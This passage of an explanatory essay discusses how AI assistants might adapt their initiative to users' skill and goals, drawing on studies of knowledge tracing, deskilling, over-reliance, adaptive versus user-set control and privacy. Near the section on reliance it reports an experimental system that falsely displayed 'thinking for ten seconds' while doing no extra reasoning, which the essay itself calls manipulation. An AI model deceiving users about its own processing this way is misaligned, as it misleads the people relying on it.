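Experiments on students support the right-hand column. The left-hand column relies more on reasoning from Anthropic's usage data. No experiment has compared all four kinds of help.

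One person can belong in different cells for different parts of a job. The accountant knows which payments should match, but she may know nothing about storing her bank password safely. If the script has to log in to her bank every night, the assistant should explain the risk and suggest a safe method, without explaining refunds to her. The trainee normally belongs in the bottom right cell, but if his broken script is about to delay his colleagues' wages, he moves to the bottom left until it works.

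Someone who wants to learn doesn't have to do everything by hand. If the trainee is practising how to match dates, the assistant can install Python and set up his files without taking away that practice. On the ladder of initiative, it can do the setup and then report it, but should only offer help with the matching. For the accountant, the assistant can write and test code without asking, but should get her approval before changing the ledger.

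The shop owner, in the bottom left cell, is the hardest to help. She has a good reason to want an assistant to take over, but can't easily tell whether it has done the job properly. If she asks for "a supplier contract", the assistant could produce one at once, and she might not notice that it doesn't cover goods damaged in transit. Asking her who should pay for damaged goods would alert her to a decision she didn't know she had to make. Such questions take time, but they supply some of the knowledge an expert would have put in the original request.

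A few good questions might help novices a great deal, since most of the improvement in Anthropic's data came between the novice and intermediate levels. The data can't confirm this, because a user who learns to answer one question about contracts hasn't necessarily become an intermediate. A long list of questions could also be as discouraging as no help, especially for someone who is already close to giving up.

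### Familiar tasks, complex tasks and serious consequences

Task familiarity matters separately from domain expertise. The accountant has reconciled the books every month for years, so she may want only a list of the entries that failed to match. If her company buys another business and she has to combine two sets of accounts for the first time, she will probably want to see more of the steps, because she knows what a correct ledger looks like but not where this job tends to go wrong.

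Familiarity can also bring complacency, so someone who wants less involvement in a familiar task doesn't necessarily need less. They may know what to check, or they may have stopped checking.

Complex tasks involve more decisions that a person might want to make, but also too many actions to approve one by one. When Anthropic studied how customers' own agents used its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

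In Claude Code, the assistant made up for some of this by asking more. It stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across all tasks, it offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in 11 per cent. An expert can make good use of such a choice, but the shop owner may first need to know what each approach would mean for her.

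Serious consequences justify more control even for experts. In the earlier calculation, an expert got more unrequested help when she could easily undo a mistake, but even an expert can't take back an email that a customer has already read. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions by customers' agents were irreversible. If the same were true of coding sessions, an expert whose instructions each led to 12 actions would have to approve an irreversible one about once every ten instructions, and she could reasonably review that many with care.

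The consequences also depend on how easily people can spot a mistake. Programmers can run tests on code before they release it. Anthropic expects people to give up step-by-step approval more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer who reviews a long contract may have to think through every clause, so delegating the draft saves her less time than delegating a script saves an accountant.

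### Where experience gives less protection

Experts can delegate safely only while they can still check the results. Bainbridge's argument implies that delegation itself may weaken this ability. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists who had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths.

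The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The drop could mean that the doctors had become less attentive or less practised at searching without AI.

There are other possible explanations, because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The centres also became busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Even with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3 per cent, below the rate from before its introduction. Loss of skill wouldn't easily explain that drop, so the patients or the pace of work may have changed. The study is a reason to keep testing experts without AI, but it doesn't establish that three months of AI use made them worse.

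Experience with AI tools may not protect people either. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflection, the need to understand and critical thinking.

Students who trusted AI more tended to use it more. A student whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on self-reported reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Choudhuri and colleagues found that none of these relationships differed significantly by students' prior experience with generative AI, or by whether they were in the earlier or later years of their degree.

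The survey only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that students don't simply grow into reflective users. Students reported on themselves at a single point in time, so those who were less reflective to begin with may have chosen to use AI more. Splitting 299 people in half also leaves groups too small to rule out a modest protective effect. Some of the published statistics are inconsistent with each other. For example, the estimate for the need to understand is negative, but its confidence interval contains only positive numbers.

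The survey also didn't test how well the students knew their subjects. Students in later years have probably learned more, but they may be taking harder courses in which they are beginners again. The result therefore concerns time at university and experience with AI. Students who know a subject well might still be better at noticing wrong answers.

Students who were more confident with technology, more comfortable with its risks or keener on it for its own sake used AI more, and those who used it more reported weaker habits. But among the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues, those who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported thinking more critically about it. The surveys differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that they measured different kinds of confidence. Skill with software makes it easier to get an answer from an assistant, but knowing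 how to do the task gives a person something to compare the answer with.

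## How initiative can adapt to the user, and who should control it

A lawyer and a shop owner who ask for the same contract need different help, so the assistant's level of initiative has to suit each of them. The user can choose that level, or the assistant can adjust it according to its estimate of the person and the task. Engineers who study cockpits and industrial plants have compared these approaches for decades, calling the first "adaptable" and the second "adaptive".

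### The adaptive loop

An adaptive assistant repeats five steps. With the trainee programmer, one round might go like this:

1. Observe signals. He writes a function that matches dates, without help, and it passes its tests.
2. Estimate his skill and goal. The assistant raises its estimate that he can match dates. His earlier messages suggest that he wants to learn.
3. Choose a level of initiative. It stops volunteering hints about dates and waits for him to ask.
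4. Observe the result. He spends fifteen minutes on refunds, gets nowhere and asks for help.
5. Update. The assistant lowers its estimate of his skill with refunds and will offer a hint sooner next time.

The second step has to cover the user's goal as well as their skill, because as skill rises, the assistant should help less with the trainee's exercises but can do more for the accountant.

Signals are also ambiguous. Fifteen quiet minutes may mean the trainee is stuck, thinking or at lunch. The help the assistant chooses in the third step affects what it can learn in the fourth, because a trainee who gets help leaves different evidence from one who works alone.

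### Estimating skill from success

Computer tutors use Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate skill. It assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and keeps a running probability that the learner has it. The method allows for slips, when someone with the skill makes a mistake, and for lucky guesses, when someone without it succeeds.

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.30 that the trainee can match dates. People with the skill slip 10 per cent of the time, so they succeed 90 per cent of the time. People without it guess right 20 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) The trainee now succeeds without help, which could have happened in two ways:

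- he has the skill and didn't slip: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- he lacks the skill and guessed right: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

The new estimate is the first figure as a share of the total:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66

A second unaided success would raise the estimate to 0.90. If he had failed the first time, it would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.05.

Now suppose the assistant does most of the work, so that people without the skill also succeed 90 per cent of the time. The second figure becomes 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and the new estimate is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30, the same as before. Skilled and unskilled users now succeed at the same rate, so neither success nor failure is evidence of skill. The estimate would still be 0.30 after the trainee had finished fifty scripts.

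Smaller amounts of help leave some information:

| Help given | Unskilled users who succeed | Estimate after one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.66 |
| A hint | 50% | 0.44 |
| Most of the work | 90% | 0.30 |

A careless designer could make two mistakes here. The first is to have the assistant treat assisted successes as unaided ones. Three of them then raise its estimate to about 0.98, and it may withdraw help from someone who has learned nothing. The second, less obvious mistake involves the small chance, which knowledge tracing normally adds after each attempt, that the learner has just picked up the skill. If that chance is 10 per cent and the assistant applies it to scripts the trainee merely pasted, the estimate climbs from 0.30 to 0.76 over ten scripts with no evidence of learning.

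The assistant therefore has to see the trainee work with less help now and then to find out what he can do. This suits a learner, because the check is also practice, but it would waste the accountant's time. The assistant should also say what it is doing ("Do you want to try this one alone first?"), since secretly withholding help to test someone raises the problems of consent discussed earlier. An easier check is to ask the trainee to explain a line of the finished script.

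### A loop that measured sweat and mouse movements

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive system that offers help when a user seems mentally overloaded, and tested it on 32 people. (This is a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments.) Participants answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which increases with arousal, while software recorded how often the mouse hovered or changed direction. The system combined these signals with the known difficulty of the question into an overload score, and offered help if the score passed a threshold. People who accepted could select any part of the question for a small language model to explain.

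The threshold started at 12 and moved after every question:

| What happened | Change in threshold | Effect on future offers |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, right answer | +1 | Slightly fewer |
| No offer, wrong answer | −4 | Many more |
| Offer accepted, right answer | −1 | Slightly more |
| Offer accepted, wrong answer | −2 | More |
| Offer declined, right answer | +4 | Many fewer |
| Offer declined, wrong answer | +2 | Fewer |

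Everyone first answered a block of 20 questions to calibrate the system, then did three more blocks in random order. One used these rules, one reversed them, and one changed the threshold at random. The help itself was the same in all three.

| Block | Correct answers (%) | Offers | Offers accepted | Need for help judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 41 | – | – | – |
| Rules as designed | 62 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 61 |
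| Random changes | 55 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 48 |
| Rules reversed | 51 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 43 |

The paper's headline gain of 21 points is measured against the calibration block, which always came first. The gain over random changes, a fairer comparison, was 7 points and statistically significant. Some of that gain may come from more help rather than better-timed help, because people accepted about three more explanations per block. Liu and colleagues argue that people must have found the offers more worth accepting, because the number of offers didn't differ significantly.

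Unlike most assistants, the system had immediate feedback on whether each answer was right and advance information about how hard each question was. An assistant helping the accountant with her commentary for the directors would have neither. The experiment also had no block with a fixed level of help and none with a help button, so it shows that adapting in a sensible direction is better than adapting badly, but not that adaptive control is better than letting people ask for help.

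In interviews, some participants said they had started waiting for the system to help. One kept waiting in a later block for help that didn't come. Another said, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway." Liu and colleagues treat this as a risk of over-reliance, but they don't report how many people waited, and they didn't test anyone afterwards without the system. When they asked about control, 22 people valued having the system take the initiative, and three wanted more say over when it did.

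The rules could encourage this waiting. Accepting help always lowers the threshold, whether the answer turns out right or wrong, so it leads to more offers. Ten accepted offers in a row would lower the threshold from 12 to 2 or less, but in knowledge tracing the same ten events would be little or no evidence about skill. One participant said that accepting help had no downside even when completely sure of the answer, and the rules would treat that person as struggling.

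An assistant can just as easily learn to take too little initiative. The personalised assistant that Xuan and colleagues trained on simulated people counts an ignored offer as a rejection, though they note that the user may only have been distracted. A busy person could unintentionally train it to stop offering help. In a further test, they randomly assigned 34 people to a version that adapted after each piece of feedback, one that never adapted, or one that alternated between the two. Over ten storyboard scenes, the adaptive version got the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Each group had only about eleven people, so Xuan and colleagues present these ratings as descriptive, not as a firm result.

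### Agents that model reliance

Some researchers have adapted assistants to how a person treats advice rather than to their skill. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave each participant 30 problems. Graduates answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Participants answered alone, saw an AI system's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Then they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

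Doctors made different mistakes depending on how much they trusted the system. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. So the researchers had the system give reasons for its recommendation when trust was below 5, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was above 8.

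They compared this with two fixed levels, never explaining and always explaining. The adaptive explanations reduced errors of reliance more than constant explanations did at the moments they were meant for. Doctors who saw supporting explanations every time became less accurate. In a later test with a real language model, people at moments of very low or high trust got 68 per cent of answers right with adaptive explanations and 58 per cent with none. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, but this is one of the few experiments to compare an adaptive system with a fixed one that offers the same kind of help.

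The adaptation worked, however, because people reported their trust after every problem, so the system didn't have to estimate it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, none of their five methods worked well. None scored above 0.5 at detecting either low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms or missed cases.

The same experiments show how a model of the user can be used to manipulate them. In one version, when trust was low, the system displayed a message that it was thinking for ten seconds, although it did no extra reasoning. This didn't improve decisions. Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept advice did reduce over-reliance when trust was high. Natarajan (2025) similarly reports in *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* that delaying an agent's suggestions reduced over-reliance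 in studies of 195 people.

An agent that can act has to predict whether people will accept its actions. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery patches. Neither the person nor the robot could see all the dangers. In the first study, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. The 29 people in the analysis scored best when it took over the steering, but most of them liked that version least. Their favorite version stopped them and explained why, although the explanations didn't improve their scores.

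In the second study, an adaptive robot continually estimated how likely each person was to comply with it, and used this to decide when to step in and whether to stop the person or take over. The 25 people in the analysis scored higher with it than with the fixed rule, and 68 per cent liked it best, against 20 per cent for the fixed rule. The adaptive robot also planned further ahead, so we can't tell from the human trials how much of the gain came from modelling the person. A version that planned ahead without such a model did worse, but it was tested only with simulated users. People played only two rounds with each robot, too few to show whether they would come to depend on it.

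A machine can also adapt by asking for help more selectively. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned when to alert an operator who was busy with a second task. It raised fewer alerts than a robot with a fixed threshold, and the human-robot team performed better. It mostly alerted the operator when it was unlikely to recover alone. An assistant could likewise save its questions for the cases it is likely to get wrong.

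### Older experiments on who switches the automation

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people watch an automated system for failures, manage resources and track a target, all at the same time. The tracking task switched between automatic and manual modes based on recordings of each person's brain activity in the first experiment, and whenever the participant chose in the second.

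The people who controlled the switching did worse at managing resources, reported a higher workload and were less aware of what the gauges showed. A plausible reason is that deciding when to switch had become a fourth task. But the two groups came from separate experiments, so differences between them could have contributed.

Other evidence is more favorable to user control. In an experiment on a simulated process plant, people trained for three hours and then worked a four-hour session in which they either chose the level of automation themselves or had it changed automatically. Neither arrangement had a clear advantage in performance, but people who chose the level themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level changed automatically with their measured performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because they could tell from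 each change how they were doing.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested a smaller choice, letting some people set how much information an automated adviser gave about its reasoning. In two experiments, they used the advice no more accurately than people given a fixed low or high amount of information. In the second experiment, choosing didn't slow them down or add to their workload. All these studies concern operators trying to perform well at that moment, so they can't show which arrangement would preserve a learner's skills.

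### The argument for adaptive control

Someone who wants assistants to set their own level of initiative could argue as follows:

1. The best level differs between people.
2. It changes as they learn.
3. People set it badly themselves.
4. The assistant can estimate it well enough.
5. Adjusting it respects them.

The research on expertise supports the first two premises. The third and fourth are mainly empirical, and the argument depends on both, because the assistant's guess could be even worse than a bad setting chosen by the user. The fifth depends on consent and on what the user would endorse on reflection, so it is much easier to defend when the user has switched adaptation on.

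The extra workload in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports the third premise, as does the finding that students who practised with GPT Base didn't notice they had learned less. People may also never change a setting, just as half of those given a chat box for their social media feed didn't use it.

The process plant example is evidence against it, as is the experiment in which students with free access to an AI tutor learned more than those who had to read alone first. People can also give good reasons for their settings. Some of the 16 people who tried SpotMe, the assistant described in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, wanted direct help while the data were unfamiliar and wanted the assistant to ask first once they knew the data better. This roughly matches the advice for learners that follows from the research on expertise.

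People seem to choose an assistant's level of initiative well only when they can feel its effects. An accountant knows whether an interruption annoyed her, but a trainee may not know that he has stopped learning. The assistant can't see hidden effects such as lost practice either while it keeps doing the work, which weakens the case for adaptive control where it otherwise looks strongest. Both the trainee and the assistant need to see how he does without help, and after that he may be able to choose a sensible level himself.

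In the fourth premise, "well enough" has to mean better than the best fixed level of initiative, not just better than chance. Suppose 70 per cent of an assistant's users want finished answers and 30 per cent want hints. If the assistant always gives answers, it misjudges 30 per cent of them. If it guesses for each user and is right 61 per cent of the time, the rate at which the sensor system recognised a need for help, it misjudges 39 per cent. Adapting would make things worse, even though the guesses are better than chance. If it asks users and gets a reliable answer from nine in ten, it misjudges only 10 per cent.

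The frozen lake experiment is evidence that an agent can estimate something useful within a few minutes, but its world was tiny and the right move was easy to define. The failure to infer trust from behaviour counts against the fourth premise, and so does the persona-trained assistant's much less accurate timing when a different model played the user. Estimates may improve with longer records and better models. For now, the premise is most plausible for small decisions that an assistant makes often and can easily correct, such as how long to wait before showing a suggestion. It is much less plausible for deciding that an adult who asked for an answer should get a hint instead.

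### Four arrangements compared

The assistant can also propose a change and ask the user to confirm it, which is a middle option between full user control and full adaptive control. For example, it might tell the trainee, "You've matched dates without help four times. Shall I stop offering hints about them?" The table compares this option with the alternatives.

| | Fixed level | User-set control | Adaptive control | Propose and confirm |
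|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High | High | Low unless the assistant explains its changes | High between changes |
| Effort for the user | None to set up, but a poor fit costs effort daily | Has to find, understand and revisit the setting | Low until something goes wrong | One decision per change |
| Who gets the wrong level | Anyone unlike the typical user | People who misjudge themselves or never change the default | People whose behaviour misleads the assistant | People who approve a bad proposal unread |
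| Privacy | No user model | Stores one setting | Needs a continuing record of behaviour | Needs a similar record |
| Accepted help read as a wish for more | Cannot happen | Happens only if the user raises the level | Can happen unnoticed | Can happen, but the user sees each step |

None of the experiments above compared all four, so these judgements rest partly on reasoning. In the closest comparison, *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, Jung (2026) showed 25 people mock-ups of a study chatbot that could change its tone and style of explanation. In one, the student switched modes by hand. In another, the chatbot switched by itself when it detected frustration or confusion. In the third, it suggested changes that the student could accept or refuse.

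The third design got the highest ratings for transparency and control, and the automatic one got the highest for simplicity. People said that manual switching "interrupted the flow" of studying, that the automatic version was unpredictable, and that the combined version might clutter the screen. For real study, eleven preferred the combined version, eight the automatic one and six the manual one. These differences could easily be due to chance. An assistant's tone also matters less than whether it does someone's exercise for them. Still, the complaints match the weaknesses in the table.

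People don't always feel more in control of an AI assistant when it takes less initiative. In *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing with AI, 17 of 30 people rated their control over the assistant on the "bad" side of the scale when they had to start each exchange. Slightly fewer, 13, did so with a version that offered suggestions without being asked.

Most participants in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) wanted guidance to adapt automatically to their expertise and task, but also wanted to control how it adapted. One group designed a setting for the user's level of experience, with buttons to like or dislike each piece of feedback. A setting like this would solve part of the assistant's hardest problem, because users could state their level of experience instead of leaving the assistant to infer it.

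People may approve proposals as automatically as they approve permission prompts. If the assistant made a proposal after every task, the trainee would soon click them away out of habit. It should instead wait until he has succeeded several times without help, and cite those successes in the same sentence as the proposal so that he can check them. When someone has been accepting everything, the assistant should also be readier to propose less help than more, since it has no other way to find out whether he still needs the help.

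### The privacy cost of a user model

Atabaki Nia and Mirhoseini (2026) point out in *The Privacy–Proactivity Paradox* that proactive help is more convenient but often relies on personal and sensitive data. Adapting initiative to the user adds to the privacy problem because the assistant also draws conclusions from that data. A record that the accountant is slow with spreadsheets, or that a doctor trusts AI advice too readily, could interest an employer or an insurer. The record could also be wrong, and the person it describes might never see it.

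Turning down an assistant's initiative doesn't necessarily protect privacy. SpotMe had separate settings for what it could observe (the screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard) and how far it could join in. Nine of the 16 people left every source on, and four of those nine allowed it only to ask first or to stay silent. One said it would then already know the context when she wanted help, but she worried about it overhearing personal conversations with her husband and wanted it to filter them out.

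These people were using the researchers' computer to explore public data, so they had less to lose by leaving everything on than they would have at home. Some also changed their behaviour to suit the system. One highlighted text on purpose because SpotMe tracked clicks, and another thought it would be tiring to click and scroll more deliberately if SpotMe couldn't listen. An assistant that monitors people for signs of struggle may therefore end up measuring signals they send intentionally.

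Designers can reduce the loss of privacy. The assistant trained on simulated people adapts on the user's own phone, so feedback doesn't have to go to the company. Adapting on the device protects the user less on a work laptop that an employer can inspect. A model that stores "prefers hints for Python" reveals less than one that records every hesitation, and the user can read and correct that entry. Asking the user once sacrifices the least privacy and the least accuracy.

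### A limit set by the user

SpotMe had a setting that limited how much initiative it could take. On "Assist" it could help directly, ask first or say nothing, on "Ask" it could only ask or say nothing, and on "Silence" it had to stay silent. After trying it, seven people chose Assist, four chose Ask and two chose Silence, while the other three said their choice would depend on the situation. Those who chose Assist didn't want constant help. One valued SpotMe's silence while she was making progress, and another would have switched to Ask if it had kept "pinging" him.

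A ceiling combines user-set and adaptive control. The user decides once how far the assistant may go, and the assistant adapts below that limit, where a bad guess does less harm. If the accountant required approval for ledger changes, the assistant could not start deleting duplicate invoices on its own, however skilled it judged her to be. It could propose a higher ceiling, but she would have to agree.

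People also need to be able to see what happens below the ceiling. SpotMe kept a log of the times it had considered helping but decided not to, and why. Before they saw the log, three people had taken its silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a request. The log helped them understand its decisions but didn't always persuade them. One person asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" after being told that it had detected confusion.

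They disagreed about what should happen after such an objection. One wanted a button for "Don't stay silent next time", while another disliked the idea that a single reaction might change later behaviour. An assistant can satisfy both by letting users mark a decision as wrong and changing its future behaviour only if they ask it to. This would also weaken the feedback loop, because accepting an offer would no longer count as asking for more.

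A ceiling limits only what the assistant does unasked, so a learner also needs to set the least it must do when asked. If the assistant decides that the learner is ready to work alone, it can stop volunteering hints without the learner's permission, because the learner can still request them. But it shouldn't refuse requested answers because it thinks the learner is skilled, unless the learner has agreed to that first, perhaps only for exercises. The assistant can then adapt how much it helps within these two limits, both of which the learner chooses.
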